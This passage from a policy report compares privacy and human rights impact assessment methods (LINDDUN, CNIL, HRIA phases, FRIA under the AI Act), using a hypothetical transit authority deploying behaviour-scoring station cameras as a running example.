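| The server loses footage that a passenger needs for a complaint | Yes: disappearance | Weakly: insecurity | Weakly: non-compliance |
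| Guards question the man who paces every morning | No | Yes: stigmatisation | Partly: linking |
| Staff match alerts with travel cards | Only if they do it without permission | Yes: re-identification | Yes: linking and identifying |
| Passengers do not know about the software | No, though a legal principle covers it | Partly: surveillance | Yes: unawareness |

LINDDUN is good at finding ways someone could learn about a person, but less good at tracing what happens to that person afterwards. Spain's supervisory authority, the AEPD, found drawbacks when it used LINDDUN for DPIAs and developed a variant, LIINE4DU, that focuses on rights and freedoms. Its categories include inaccuracy and exclusion, which both apply to a passenger whom guards turn away by mistake.

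A sensible approach for the station cameras is to use NIST's catalogue for harm by design and CNIL's feared events for harm from failure, then check the flows to the vendor and the travel-card database with LINDDUN. This recommendation is based on how the methods work, because there is little evidence of how well they perform. *On the Evaluation of Privacy Impact Assessment and Privacy Risk Assessment Methodologies*, a review by Wairimu, Iwaya and colleagues, found that researchers had rarely evaluated how published methods perform in practice and had validated most of them only in limited studies.

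### Action plan and residual risk

The controller next rates each risk for likelihood and severity. The EDPB calls the result the inherent risk, although it already takes into account the safeguards in the original plan. The controller then adds measures against the risks it cannot accept and rates them again to determine the residual risk, the risk that remains after those measures.

In the stations, suppose the original plan already required guards to watch the clip before they approach anyone. The action plan might add these measures:

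| Risk | Additional measure | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Guards share clips | Clips play only in a locked app and vanish after ten minutes | A guard can still film the screen |
| Guards keep stopping the man who paces | The vendor removes pacing from the behaviours that raise the score | Other unusual movements still trigger alerts |
| The homeless woman leaves | The authority turns off alerts for lingering at night | Daytime alerts continue |
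| The vendor keeps clips of innocent people | The contract forbids the vendor to reuse clips | The authority cannot easily check whether it complies |

Removing pacing and lingering will probably also cause the software to miss some thieves. The authority should therefore repeat the necessity test, since it can no longer rely on evidence about the original version. CNIL describes a PIA as a process that can take several rounds, and a change like this one is a good reason for another round.

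The division between planned and additional measures can make the risk look lower than it is. If the authority counts every safeguard as planned, including ones it has not built, the inherent risk looks low from the start and the action plan can stay empty. A reader should therefore check the status column before trusting the rating. Spiekermann-Hoff and Oetzel offer a further check, in which the assessor numbers every threat and matches it to at least one control. This exposes any threats without a control, which the assessor has to record as residual risk.

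The plan must also state who is responsible, the deadlines and how the authority will monitor the measures. CEDPO wants to shorten it to the measure, its owner, the timeframe and the effect on residual risk. That seems enough for the stations if the owner has the power to act. A data protection officer cannot make a vendor retrain its software, but the manager who signs the contract may be able to.

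### Where the procedure breaks

All the later steps depend on the description of the system, and descriptions tend to be incomplete. The EDPB requires controllers to state what they have left out of the assessment and why, but they can do this only for things they know about. The guards might, for example, have a private group chat where they post pictures of "regulars" so that the next shift recognises them. The chat would appear in neither the vendor's manual nor the network diagram, yet it would probably endanger the homeless woman more than the server does.

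An assessor would find the chat only by spending a shift with the guards. CEDPO warns against the misconception that the data protection officer should produce the DPIA alone. It wants the EDPB to state that operational, technical and business staff should contribute, and it wants the form to be easier for them to use.

Suppliers are another weak point. The EDPB wants the description to cover every company that handles the data for the controller, including subcontractors. The authority has a contract with one vendor, but that vendor may rent servers from a cloud company and pay another firm to label the false-alarm clips, which could mean that people in a third country look at passengers' faces. The GDPR requires the vendor to get the authority's authorisation before using subcontractors, but a general authorisation in the contract can satisfy this rule even if nobody at the authority knows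 what the subcontractors do.

CEDPO thinks that for processors and subcontractors it may often be enough to record their role, the categories of their tasks and the existence of a contract. This is reasonable for a company that hosts a staff canteen menu. In the stations, it would produce an entry such as "video labelling services", which leaves out what a passenger would most want to know.

The authority may know even less about how the vendor trained the software. Unlike the combined template from DPD en xarxa, the EDPB's draft has no specific questions on AI, and CEDPO has asked for a short section on issues such as bias, accuracy and human oversight. But even good questions are of limited use if the vendor treats the answers as trade secrets. The authority should then record that it does not know, and treat that as a reason to doubt its own ratings.

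The third problem is that the authority lists the personal data on the form before launch, but the software produces new information every day. After six months, the stored outlines and alerts might show that a man walks more stiffly than he used to, or that he gets off every Tuesday at the station next to a dialysis clinic. Both are information about his health that was not on the list.

*Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2023) analysed 321 documented AI privacy incidents and found that AI creates some new risks and worsens others. The new risks include physiognomy, the practice of judging people's character or traits from their appearance. Software that infers bad intentions from a person's gait comes close to this. The risks that AI worsens include secondary use, meaning the use of data for a purpose other than the original one.

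The template has a field for secondary uses. CEDPO accepts the need for it but does not want controllers to have to anticipate purely speculative uses. In the stations, it is difficult to separate these from foreseeable ones. If the vendor already advertises a future version that detects drunkenness, the authority can foresee that use and should assess it. It cannot be expected to foresee that someone will one day diagnose Parkinson's disease from the outlines. But it could limit future inferences without predicting them by deleting the outlines after an hour instead of keeping them for a year, and the alerts would work just as well.

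## The human rights assessment step by step

The data-flow map in a DPIA covers the people the cameras film, but an HRIA team also looks for people who have stopped using the stations and no longer appear in footage. The Danish Institute for Human Rights divides the work on digital projects into five phases, and Kernell and Veiberg expect a team to return to earlier phases as it learns more.

| Phase | What goes in | What comes out |
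|---|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Desk research on the product, the country and the people affected; a few early interviews | Terms of reference, a list of people to consult, an assessment team |
| Data collection and context analysis | Interviews, focus groups, statistics, the organisation's own records | A description of how far people enjoy their rights now, and indicators for measuring change |
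| Analysing impacts | That description, human rights law, experience from similar projects | A list of actual and potential harms, with the rights concerned, the organisation's part in each harm and its severity |
| Prevention, mitigation and remedy | The list of harms | A management plan with named people, a budget and a monitoring schedule |
| Reporting and evaluation | The findings and the plan | A report, ideally public, and lessons for the next assessment |

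### Scoping and context

Kernell and Veiberg (2020) say in *Phase 1* that scoping should cover the product's business model and possible uses, the country's laws, and how well people can enforce their rights in practice. The business model matters in the stations because the vendor uses its customers' clips to improve its product and so has a reason to want more of them.

The scope should also leave room to investigate unexpected effects. Kernell and Veiberg give the example of a city where facial recognition in some areas seems to cause more violence in areas without it. Pickpockets might likewise move from the platforms to the bus stops outside, and a team limited to the stations would miss the people robbed at the bus stops.

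The result is the terms of reference, a document that sets out the purpose, method, expertise, timetable and budget. It should require a management plan, because otherwise the work can end with a list of recommendations that nobody has to carry out. It should also provide for the assessors to check progress, for instance after one or two years.

Kernell and Veiberg insist that the assessment team be independent of the company. Employees may find it hard to recommend something expensive, and the people they interview may not trust them. But if outsiders do the assessment, staff may feel that the risks are not their responsibility. The suggested compromise is a steering group of company staff, assessors and other stakeholders, with the assessors alone analysing the findings and writing the report.

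In the second phase, the team describes the current state of people's rights. Kernell and Veiberg (2020) warn in *Phase 2* against treating this description as a neutral baseline, where a project passes if it makes nothing worse. If guards already stop teenagers without good reason, software that keeps the number of stops the same is still part of the problem.

They also call for separate figures for different groups, because averages can hide who bears the harm. At five false alarms a day, the average passenger's risk is tiny, but if the man who paces sets off an alert most mornings, he accounts for about a fifth of the false alarms.

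Before launch, the team can only forecast harm. Passengers may not be able to judge software they have never encountered, so the team may also have to consult organisations that know the technology or represent the people affected. After launch, the team can compare its forecasts with what happened, using indicators it chose earlier. For the stations, these might be whether a written rule limits what guards may do after an alert, how many guards have been trained in it, and how many people guards stop, broken down by age and disability.

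### Ten criteria for a good HRIA

Kernell and Veiberg set out ten criteria, five for the process and five for the content.

1. **Participation:** affected people or their representatives take part in every phase, including the design of the measures.
2. **Non-discrimination:** the team removes obstacles to taking part, for example by offering transport or holding women-only meetings.
3. **Empowerment:** people have time, a clear explanation of the technology and, if they need it, independent advice before they give their views.
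4. **Transparency:** participants know the timetable and how the system works, and the organisation publishes the findings as far as it safely can.
5. **Accountability:** the team has human rights expertise, and named people have the resources to carry out the measures.
6. **Benchmark:** the team judges effects against international human rights standards and explains why it has left out any right.
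7. **Scope of impacts:** the team looks beyond the harm that the organisation causes itself, to harm that builds up from several organisations' activities and to grievances left by earlier projects.
8. **Severity:** the team rates consequences for people, and not for the business, and takes those people's views into account.
9. **Mitigation:** the plan addresses every harm, the most severe first, and tries to avoid harm before reducing or repairing it.
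10. **Access to remedy:** people can complain about both the system and the assessment, and they keep their right to go to court.

The Danish Institute drew the criteria from existing guidance, literature and practice, then adapted them to digital projects. The criteria describe what practitioners consider good work, which is weaker support than a comparison showing that HRIAs that meet them prevent more harm. They can also conflict with each other. To take part fully, the homeless woman might have to tell consultants hired by the transit authority where she sleeps, which could lead to her removal. An organisation that works with homeless people could speak for her, but the team would then hear about her experience second-hand.

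### The stations, right by right

In *Phase 3*, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) define an adverse impact as an action or omission that limits a person's ability to enjoy their human rights, wholly or in part. People's own sense of harm is evidence of an impact but is not conclusive, since some people blame a system for harm it did not cause and others never learn that it harmed them. The team therefore takes the rights one at a time and asks what could limit each. For the station cameras, it could reasonably start with six rights.

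| Right | Question | What the team might find | Is it on the data-flow map? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Who watches people, and do they know? | The software scores every passenger's movements, and most passengers are unaware of it | Yes |
| Non-discrimination | Do some groups fare worse, even under a neutral rule? | People with an unusual gait set off more alerts, and guards approach some groups more readily than others | Partly: the alerts are, the guards' choices are not |
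| Peaceful assembly | Does the system discourage people from gathering? | People on their way to a demonstration avoid the station nearest to it | No |
| Freedom of movement | Does it stop people from travelling or put them off? | Guards turn people away, and the man who paces gives up the train | No |
| Liberty and security | Can an alert lead to a search or detention? | Guards hold a passenger until the police arrive because the software flagged him | No |
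| Remedy | Can someone learn what happened, complain and get a result? | Guards do not tell passengers that software prompted the stop | Partly: the storage periods are |

The map stops at the guard's reply of "genuine" or "false alarm", but the important events for the rights to liberty and non-discrimination come after that. The team would ask whether the passenger is free to leave, what guards may search, and how long people wait for the police. Kernell and Veiberg describe a similar case in which a police force buys body-language software to pick out suspects, and wrongful arrests of ethnic and racial minorities rise.

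Discrimination can come from the software or from the guards. Scoring people for pacing looks neutral but puts some people with disabilities at a disadvantage, which human rights law treats as indirect discrimination. Guards could be biased even if the software flagged every group equally. The vendor would have trouble noticing this, because it receives only the clips that guards marked as false alarms. If guards tend to mark mistaken alerts about teenagers as "genuine", those clips never reach the vendor, and the software does not improve for teenagers.

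A DPIA team that asked carefully about harm by design might also have identified the man who paces. It would be less likely to identify people who stay away, because they leave no data. Someone planning to attend a protest may wrongly believe that the cameras recognise faces and stay at home. Her freedom of assembly has then suffered even though the authority has processed no data about her.

It is easy to claim that any camera has effects like this, so the team needs evidence. It could compare passenger numbers at the station nearest the main square on demonstration days before and after the software starts running, and ask the organisers whether people changed their routes. If it finds no difference, the team should report that.

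The two assessments conflict over remedy. Deleting the moving outlines after an hour is a sensible privacy measure, but a passenger who complains the next day cannot find out why the software flagged him. The ordinary footage would show what he did but not how the software analysed it. The authority could keep the outline and the score only for alerts that led a guard to approach someone, and delete them when the period for complaints ends.

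A finished HRIA would need to cover more than six rights. The homeless woman's loss of a place to sleep affects her right to an adequate standard of living, which includes housing. If managers use the alert app to time how quickly each guard replies, the assessment would also need to cover the guards' labour rights.

In a contribution to Kernell and Veiberg's guidance, Isabel Ebert calls privacy a "gateway" right because intruding on it can harm many other rights. An insurer that obtains fitness data, for example, may charge someone more or refuse cover. This is why a DPIA is a good place to start, but Ebert adds that data-driven business can affect virtually all human rights. In the stations example, the protester who stays at home shows the limit of assessing privacy alone.

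The consultancy BSR uses a method called futures thinking to identify harms that nobody has seen yet. The team picks a plausible development, works out its consequences and the consequences of those, and compares them with a list of human rights. For example, the police might ask to receive the station alerts live. Officers would then respond instead of guards, and migrants without papers might avoid the trains. Some of them would miss hospital appointments, which affects their right to health. The authority could prevent this by ruling now that only its own guards receive alerts.

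An HRIA is less useful for deciding whether the software is worth having. It is designed to find harm, so it only briefly mentions benefits such as fewer thefts, and safety for many passengers cannot cancel harm to one. This keeps the interests of the majority from overriding the rights of the man who paces, but passengers also have a right to security, and a public authority has to weigh his rights against theirs. The four-phase method in *Practical fundamental rights impact assessments* requires the organisation to justify why the risks to rights are proportionate before it chooses its safeguards. An authority that follows the Danish method can take this proportionality assessment from its DPIA.

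### Causing, contributing and being linked

The team also has to establish how each organisation is involved in a harm, because this determines what that organisation should do. The UN Guiding Principles distinguish three kinds of involvement. These categories are written for companies, so the table assumes that a private company runs the stations.

| Involvement | Example | What the company should do |
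|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | The operator's guards search passengers merely because the software flagged them | Stop or prevent the harm, and provide remedy for harm already done |
| It contributes to the harm | The vendor knows that its software often flags people with disabilities and does not warn buyers | Stop or prevent its contribution, use its influence on the others involved, and help to provide remedy |
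| It is directly linked to the harm through a business relationship | A cloud company hosts the vendor's servers | Use its influence to prevent or reduce the harm, and seek more influence if it has too little; it may help with remedy but does not have to |

The lighter duties in the last row would not apply to a public transit authority, because it is part of the state and human rights law binds it directly. The authority would still need to understand the distinction to know what it can demand from its suppliers.

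The vendor's role is the hardest to classify. Kernell and Veiberg treat the developer that sold off-the-shelf body-language software to the police as directly linked to the wrongful arrests, but the developer of a hiring algorithm as contributing to discrimination, because it knew the risk and did not tell its customers. The cases differ mainly in what each developer knew and did, which could tempt a vendor to learn as little as possible about its buyers. Another of their examples weakens that incentive. A company whose data-collection software ends up being used for government surveillance of political opponents contributes to the harm, because it should have known about that use.

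A company that knows it is linked to a harm and does nothing may become a contributor. The authority should therefore tell the vendor in writing about the man who paces, so that the vendor cannot later claim ignorance. Kernell and Veiberg caution against letting arguments over the exact category delay action. The order of work depends on how severe the harm is, so a company may have to deal with a grave harm it is only linked to before a lesser one it contributes to.

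### Leverage, mitigation and remedy

In *Phase 4*, Kernell and Veiberg (2020) use "leverage" to mean a company's ability to change the conduct of another organisation that causes harm. Much of this leverage comes from contracts. A vendor can list forbidden uses, reserve the right to check how the customer uses the product, or sell only to approved customers for approved purposes. A buyer can make human rights standards a condition of bidding.

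The authority therefore has the most leverage before it signs. Afterwards, it may be one small customer asking for an expensive change to a product that the vendor sells everywhere. Kernell and Veiberg advise a company with too little leverage to build more by training its partner or acting with others. Several transit authorities could jointly refuse to buy software that scores pacing, provided they stayed within competition and procurement law.

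When a company is linked to a harm only through a business partner, it may consider ending the relationship. It should weigh how severe the harm is, how much leverage it has, how important the relationship is, and whether leaving would itself harm people's rights. If the vendor stopped working with the stations but the software kept running, passengers could be left with a system that nobody updates or corrects.

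The management plan follows an order of preference. Applied to the stations, it would look roughly like this:

- avoid the harm, by buying software that only detects a person on the tracks;
- reduce it, by removing pacing from the score;
- restore the person's position, by apologising to the man, deleting the alerts about him and making sure that guards know not to stop him;
- compensate him if the other steps are impossible or do not work.

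Environmental assessors sometimes allow a developer to offset damage in one place with an improvement in another. Kernell and Veiberg rule this out for human rights. Free travel for homeless people, for example, would not make up for forcing a homeless woman out of her shelter. They also reject compensation as the default remedy, since money alone can leave the harm in place.

The plan should set out who monitors what, how often, and what happens if a measure fails. Complaints can reveal uses and harms that the assessors did not foresee. In the stations, a sudden drop in complaints could mean that the guards have improved or that passengers have given up complaining, so the authority would need to compare the number of complaints with the number of stops.

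### Reporting

Kernell and Veiberg (2020), in *Phase 5*, regard publishing a final report as an integral part of an HRIA. The report should explain the method and its limits, the findings, the measures and the plan for monitoring them. If publication would put people at risk, the company can publish a summary or present the findings in meetings, ideally only while it works towards full disclosure. Google's published summary on celebrity recognition has a separate section on industry-wide problems that no single company could fix.

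The report should also reach the people who took part, in a language and format they can use. This is difficult for a social media platform that millions of people in many countries use in many ways. It is easier for the station software, which has one main use in a few fixed places, so posters, staff and local organisations could reach most of the people concerned.

### Three variants

*A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments*, which ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights published on 12 December 2025, adapts this approach to the AI Act. It is aimed mainly at public bodies, and AlgorithmWatch contributed much of its questionnaire. ECNL's *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* describes five phases. An organisation first plans and scopes the assessment, then analyses and mitigates harm. In the third phase, it decides whether to deploy the system and publishes a summary.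 In the fourth, it monitors and reviews the system. The fifth phase, consultation, runs throughout the process.

The separate decision on deployment is the most useful change for the transit authority. ECNL considers it a good sign if the organisation considered using no AI at all, and a bad sign if the FRIA reads like a justification for a decision already made. Ioana Tuta of the Danish Institute says the team needs a mandate to advise against deployment. Without one, the new phase can become a formality, since the authority may already have signed the contract.

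The Catalan data protection authority, APDCAT, presented its FRIA model on 28 January 2025, according to DigiMed's *Policy impact & dissemination*. The DPD en xarxa community developed it in a working group led by Mantelero, who told APDCAT that the biggest challenge was keeping it simple, because most such models have too many variables and questions. He thinks data protection officers, with the right training, are the best people to carry out the assessment. Giving them the task makes the FRIA cheaper and easier to combine with the DPIA, but it also creates a risk Mantelero has described, that people used to data protection categories will fit every harm into them.

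The group tested the model on cases in education, social benefits, hiring and biomedical research. Mantelero singles out the results at the bank CaixaBank as quite positive and thinks the cases confirm that the model works in practice. Croatia's data protection authority has since adopted it. These signs are encouraging, but Mantelero led the model's development. The four areas also differ from a station. In hiring or benefits, the organisation usually has a file on each person affected, whereas strangers pass through a station and some of the people harmed never appear in the data. Using the model there would therefore mean trying it on a new kind of problem.

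HUDERIA comes from the Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organisation separate from the EU. Its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted the methodology in November 2024 to support the Council's new treaty on AI. The methodology is not binding, and countries that join the treaty may adapt it or use another method. It has four parts: an analysis of the risks in the system's context, a process for engaging the people affected, an assessment of the risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. The committee planned to follow it with the HUDERIA Model, which would offer more practical tools and recommendations.

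HUDERIA differs from the other two mainly in covering democracy and the rule of law as well as individual rights. This would help with the demonstration, because a city where protesters expect to be watched on the way has a weaker public life, even if each person who avoids the station loses little and perhaps none of them would complain. However, HUDERIA's 2024 methodology is more general than the ECNL guide and leaves an authority with more to work out for itself. For the station cameras, the ECNL guide is the best starting point of the three, with HUDERIA's questions about democracy added.

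### Where the method breaks

A thorough HRIA takes time. Telia's assessments took about two months each, and if the roughly 50 interviews covered all six countries, the consultants spoke to an average of about eight people per country. That is enough to hear from the main organisations, but the consultants could easily miss a small group with an unusual problem. An authority that wanted to interview passengers with disabilities, homeless people, teenagers, guards and protest organisers at several stations would need more time, and the vendor might update the software before the assessment was finished.

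Kernell and Veiberg recommend a team of human rights specialists, people with local knowledge and the right languages, and sometimes engineers who can tell whether a proposed change is feasible. They note that a small budget restricts the choice of team members, which can be a particular problem while a product is still in development. Changes are cheapest at that stage. A team without an engineer might recommend that the vendor "reduce bias" but be unable to say which part of the score to change.

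Vendors also have little access to what their customers do. Dunstan Allison-Hope of BSR says the interplay between a product's design and its real-life use is a significant challenge for assessors. The vendor of the station software does not see a guard following the same teenager every afternoon, and contract terms help only if someone checks that they are followed. The vendor could check by collecting more clips and information about the guards' actions, but then it would be watching more passengers in order to protect them. It would be better for the authority to let an independent assessor inspect its records and spend time in the stations, and to give the vendor only the findings it needs to correct the software.

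## What the assessments cover beyond legal compliance

An impact assessment also covers the effects of conduct that breaks no rule. A guard who follows the same teenager on camera every afternoon may be acting within the rules, because the station is open to the public and the transit authority's policy may not mention how long a guard can watch someone. A compliance check would find no breach and end there. In an impact assessment, the authority has to say how the watching affects the teenager and whether it could be avoided, for instance by telling guards to move on once they have watched a clip and seen nothing wrong.

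The authority can also break the law without leaving any passenger worse off, for example by failing to sign the data-processing contract that the GDPR requires with its vendor. It has to correct a breach, but it can choose whether to address lawful harm, so someone inside the authority has to argue for that change.

The questions of whether a use is intrusive and whether it is unlawful overlap in the data protection impact assessment's test of necessity and proportionality, since a use that fails the test is both. The answers differ most clearly in six situations.

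### Harm that a compliance check can miss

Some lawful uses of data-driven technologies still cause harm. In an interview for FRA's *Assessing High-risk Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an organisation that uses hiring software said such software can be biased against introverts as well as people of a certain age. Discrimination law covers age but not introversion, so a recruiter could lawfully reject applicants for being introverted.

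A data-driven system can harm people whose data it never processes. Suppose a transit authority uses passenger counts to decide which stations to leave unstaffed at night. The counts identify no one, so the GDPR does not apply, but a wheelchair user who needs a guard to put out the ramp can no longer get home. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), the European digital rights network EDRi and eight other organisations argue that harm to rights can come from automation itself, from a system's design or from data about no one in particular.

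Harm to a group may not be visible in any single case. One expert told FRA that software for rating prisoners' risk appeared to give Roma prisoners systematically higher ratings, a pattern no prisoner could detect from his own rating alone. The organisation that uses the software cited two audits that found no bias in the variables. The expert and the audits could both be right, because a variable such as a prisoner's past can look neutral and still correlate with being Roma.

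Effects also build up across systems that are each acceptable on their own. If a city's hospitals, benefits office and transit helpline all rent the same speech recognition system, and it can't understand a man with a stammer, he has the same problem with all of them. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) notes that Article 27 of the AI Act does not require a fundamental rights impact assessment for every cloud contract or model partnership. Each organisation can therefore assess its own use properly while nobody assesses their shared dependence on one system.

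Customers may misuse a product that complies with every rule. For example, a station manager could use alerts about people lingering to find out which cleaners take long breaks. The AI Act requires the vendor of a high-risk system to warn buyers about foreseeable misuse that could endanger rights. In an impact assessment, the vendor would also consider changing the product so that it never flags staff.

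Finally, the law may be weak or may itself breach human rights. EDRi and its partners object that European companies can export AI systems that they may not sell in the EU. If a country has no rule against software that reads employees' emotions, a vendor could sell it there, and the sale would pass a check against local law. In a country that bans gay rights marches and orders station operators to give the police footage of people travelling to one, obeying the law would itself cause harm. Under the UN Guiding Principles, companies should respect human rights whether or not national law requires it. Assessors who apply that standard might advise a vendor not to sell its system in such a country, or to sell only a version that stores no footage.

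### What DPIAs look at in practice

In principle, a DPIA should catch some of this harm, because Article 35 of the GDPR refers to risks to the "rights and freedoms of natural persons", which means all the rights of every person. *Analysis and Constructive Criticism of the Official Data Protection Impact Assessment* (2025) quotes this wording in its critique of the DPIA for Germany's Covid-19 tracing app.

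The same article then requires the controller to assess the impact on "the protection of personal data", which is much narrower than rights and freedoms. A later paragraph mentions rights and freedoms again, but only those of data subjects, the people whose data the controller processes. A protester who stays at home because she fears the cameras is not a data subject. She might be considered at the last step, where the planned safeguards must take account of "other persons concerned". A controller can therefore find support in the text for a narrow reading.

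Most controllers seem to read it that way. Mantelero concludes that DPIAs barely address other rights, but he does not say how many he studied and cites earlier research for support. In that research, *An evidence-based methodology for human rights impact assessment (HRIA)*, Mantelero and Esposito (2024) analysed more than 700 decisions and documents from the data protection authorities of six countries and found that human rights already underpin the decisions. If so, regulators reason more broadly than the controllers they supervise, but regulators' documents cannot show what share of controllers' DPIAs are narrow.

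*Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Mantelero's 2026 note for the European Commission's research ethics team repeats the finding. Because the finding and the note come from the same author, the note adds little independent support.

For *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026), Wairimu, Iwaya and Alaqra interviewed 26 privacy professionals in 17 countries between February and April 2025. Of the 22 who explained how they identify risks, 11 relied on brainstorming, discussion or experience, seven looked for potential harm to the people the data describes, and five started from the GDPR's principles or similar privacy goals. An assessor who starts from a principle such as data minimisation will look for unnecessary data, and is unlikely to identify a harm such as guards turning away a passenger.

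Several interviewees saw a PIA mainly as a way to manage the organisation's risks. One said it was "focused on the impact on the organisation". Others distinguished it from a DPIA, which they understood to be about risks to people. The researchers recruited interviewees through their professional networks, so the sample does not show how common these views are in the profession.

Outsiders can rarely check how much a DPIA covers. Of the 21 people who discussed publication with Wairimu and colleagues, ten said that DPIAs are not shared outside the organisation and five said that theirs were. The view that DPIAs are narrow is therefore well informed and widely shared, but nobody has measured it on a representative sample.

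### Interviews with makers and users of high-risk AI

The EU's fundamental rights agency published its study of high-risk AI on 4 December 2025. Its researchers held 38 interviews in Germany, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden between summer 2024 and early 2025. Eleven were with providers, 10 with deployers, five with organisations that were both, and 12 with independent or formerly involved experts. The researchers asked about systems in asylum, education, employment, law enforcement and public benefits. They also spoke to 18 members of the public, in small groups or individually.

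None of the providers or deployers assessed fundamental rights in a structured way. Their assessments mostly covered data protection, technical performance, and legal or business risks. Some also tested for bias, and awareness of discrimination had grown since the agency's similar study in 2020. But beyond data protection and discrimination, interviewees often overlooked the right most relevant to their own work.

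| Area | Interviews with providers and deployers | What they raised | A right that none of them named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum | 6 | Bias or data protection in every interview; access to a remedy in five | Liberty, if the output contributes to a decision to detain someone |
| Education | 5 | Bias in all five, privacy or data protection in four | Education |
| Employment | 4 | Mainly bias by gender, ethnicity or age | Freedom to choose an occupation and to work |
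| Law enforcement | 3 | Bias in one, where the deployer said audits had ruled it out | Presumption of innocence |
| Public benefits | 8 | Bias in five, privacy or data protection in five | Social security and social assistance |

An assessment may never happen if it is required only when a technology processes personal data. One police force, for example, used software to estimate whether reports of theft or burglary were false. According to one expert, the police did no assessment because they believed the software processed no personal data, though another expert disputed this. Experts also warned that, whether or not it processed personal data, the software could wrongly cast doubt on people who speak the language poorly, such as tourists and immigrants.

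Many interviewees relied on a person to check the software's output as a safeguard, but FRA found it mostly unclear why interviewees had chosen their safeguards or whether anyone had tested them. One employer that had measured bias by gender and age said the exercise raised awareness but led to no new policy.

The table partly reflects whether interviewees described harms in terms of rights. Several people in education accepted that the software could misjudge a child's reading, and one provider in public benefits mentioned loss of income, but they did not connect these harms to rights. This still matters, because someone who does not connect a wrong reading score to the right to education will not look up what that right requires. FRA acknowledges that the sample is small and not representative. Most interviews also took place before organisations had any official guidance on FRIAs, so the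 study describes the starting point and cannot show what the legal duty will achieve.

### Breadth and enforceability

Some specialists worry that broadening a narrow assessment makes it vague. Mantelero and Esposito place human rights between a focus on personal data, which narrows the regulation of AI, and a focus on ethics, which broadens it. Mantelero considers ethical principles too vague to guide an assessment. For example, a regulator can do little with a promise to treat passengers fairly, whereas a prohibition of discrimination comes with definitions, past judgments and a court that can enforce it.

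The interviews for FRA give some support to his objection that a voluntary HRIA leaves the company free to ignore the findings. One provider said that too few customers had shown interest in fundamental rights to justify writing internal guidelines. When customers show so little interest, only a legal duty is likely to make a provider start this work.

Other specialists worry that once assessments are mandatory, they will become checklists. ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights call the temptation to reduce a FRIA to a checklist "strong and inherently dangerous". Experience with DPIAs supports this concern. Of the 24 people who discussed the benefits of a DPIA with Wairimu and colleagues, 11 named compliance and governance as the main one, and several said that the lighter versions came close to box-ticking. One interviewee said that a good template can ensure that people fill in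 every field, but not that what they write is correct.

Some lawyers think a legally required assessment can be more than paperwork. Pasqualone's *Impact Assessments and the Protection of Fundamental Rights* treats the DPIA as a tool for assessing and reducing risk, and draws on recent decisions by Italy's data protection authority. However, those decisions come from cases in which a regulator intervened, and most DPIAs never reach a regulator.

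Much of the disagreement comes from confusing a legal duty to carry out assessments with a legal definition of harm. The case for a duty is strong, given how little the interviewees did without one. Using the law to define harm is riskier, because only courts can decide whether someone has violated a right, and for new technology there may be no judgment to consult. Assessors who record only what a court would probably condemn will leave out most of the six situations above, but if they record anything that anyone dislikes, the authority will have no way to decide what to fix first.

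A workable middle course is to use human rights law to identify and describe the interests at stake, but to take harms seriously even when a violation is unlikely. For example, the authority can change the software even if the man who paces could not win a discrimination case. The last step of FRA's method fits this approach, because the organisation decides whether the interference is necessary and whether the benefits justify the risks, including in comparison with ways of reaching the same goal without AI. If an assessment can never conclude that a lawful system should not be used, it only checks legal compliance.

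Covering more rights also takes more work. *ADAPT Centre Contribution on Implementation of the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that earlier impact assessments examined one right or a group of related rights, whereas a FRIA seems to require a review of all of them. One company that helps organisations assess AI uses a list of questions on 50 rights, and an expert there told FRA that describing the system and its setting first lets them set aside the irrelevant ones. This saves time, but a team could easily drop freedom of assembly from the station assessment on the grounds that the software has nothing to do with protests. FRA recommends a safer approach, in which official guidance covers privacy, equality and access to a remedy in every case and gives examples of further rights for each area of use.

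### Whether cross-references will narrow the FRIA

The 2026 amendment allows a deployer to refer to its data protection impact assessment (DPIA) or copy from it. EDRi and its partners accept that this can avoid duplication where the DPIA really covers the same point, but they fear that deployers will claim it covers everything and do little or no separate work on rights. In their experience, the vast majority of controllers concentrate on data security.

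ECNL's *AI Omnibus* (2026) is more relaxed than the joint paper, which ECNL also signed. ECNL had recommended cross-references in its own guide, and it welcomed a text that still obliges deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights. During the negotiations it had feared that DPIAs would in effect replace FRIAs.

There is also a good argument for reusing DPIAs in FRIAs, because staff who have to describe the same cameras twice will probably spend less effort on the second description. The professionals who spoke to Wairimu and colleagues discussed building FRIAs on top of DPIAs, and some worried about assessment fatigue. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) proposes software that would still keep a separate step for rights, in which the user works out whether each possible consequence of the system affects a particular right of the people concerned.

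Reuse would save the stations a good deal of work on the first two parts of the FRIA and much less on the others.

| Part of the FRIA | What the authority can take from its DPIA | What it still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| How it will use the system | The route from camera to guard's phone | What guards may do to a passenger |
| How long and how often | All of it | Nothing, if the DPIA is up to date |
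| Who is affected | Passengers and staff on camera | People who stay away |
| Specific harms | Misuse of clips, false alarms, wrongful sharing | Searches, detention, lost shelter, avoided protests |
| Human oversight | Who can see an alert | Whether guards can and do overrule it |
| What happens if harm occurs | Handling of data breaches and requests for data | Complaints about being stopped |

A thorough DPIA team might already have covered some of the last column. Cross-referencing the DPIA is riskiest when it was narrow, because its gaps then carry over into the FRIA. The authority could reduce this risk by listing the people and harms for the FRIA before opening the DPIA.

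Unless the deployer attaches the passages it relies on, the market surveillance authority that receives the result will still have only a reference to a document it has never seen.

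## Rating how severe and how likely a harm is

Once a team has listed the harms a system could cause, it has to decide which to deal with first and which it can accept. Nearly every method does this by rating severity and likelihood. But the methods define these terms differently, so the same harm can rank high under one method and low under another.

### The privacy scales

CNIL uses four levels, with the same names for severity and likelihood.

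| Level | Severity: what the people affected face | Likelihood: how easily a risk source could make it happen |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | No effect, or inconveniences they easily overcome | It does not seem possible |
| Limited | Significant inconveniences they can overcome with some difficulty | It seems difficult |
| Significant | Serious consequences they should be able to overcome, but with real difficulty | It seems possible |
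| Maximum | Serious or irreversible consequences they may not overcome | It seems extremely easy |

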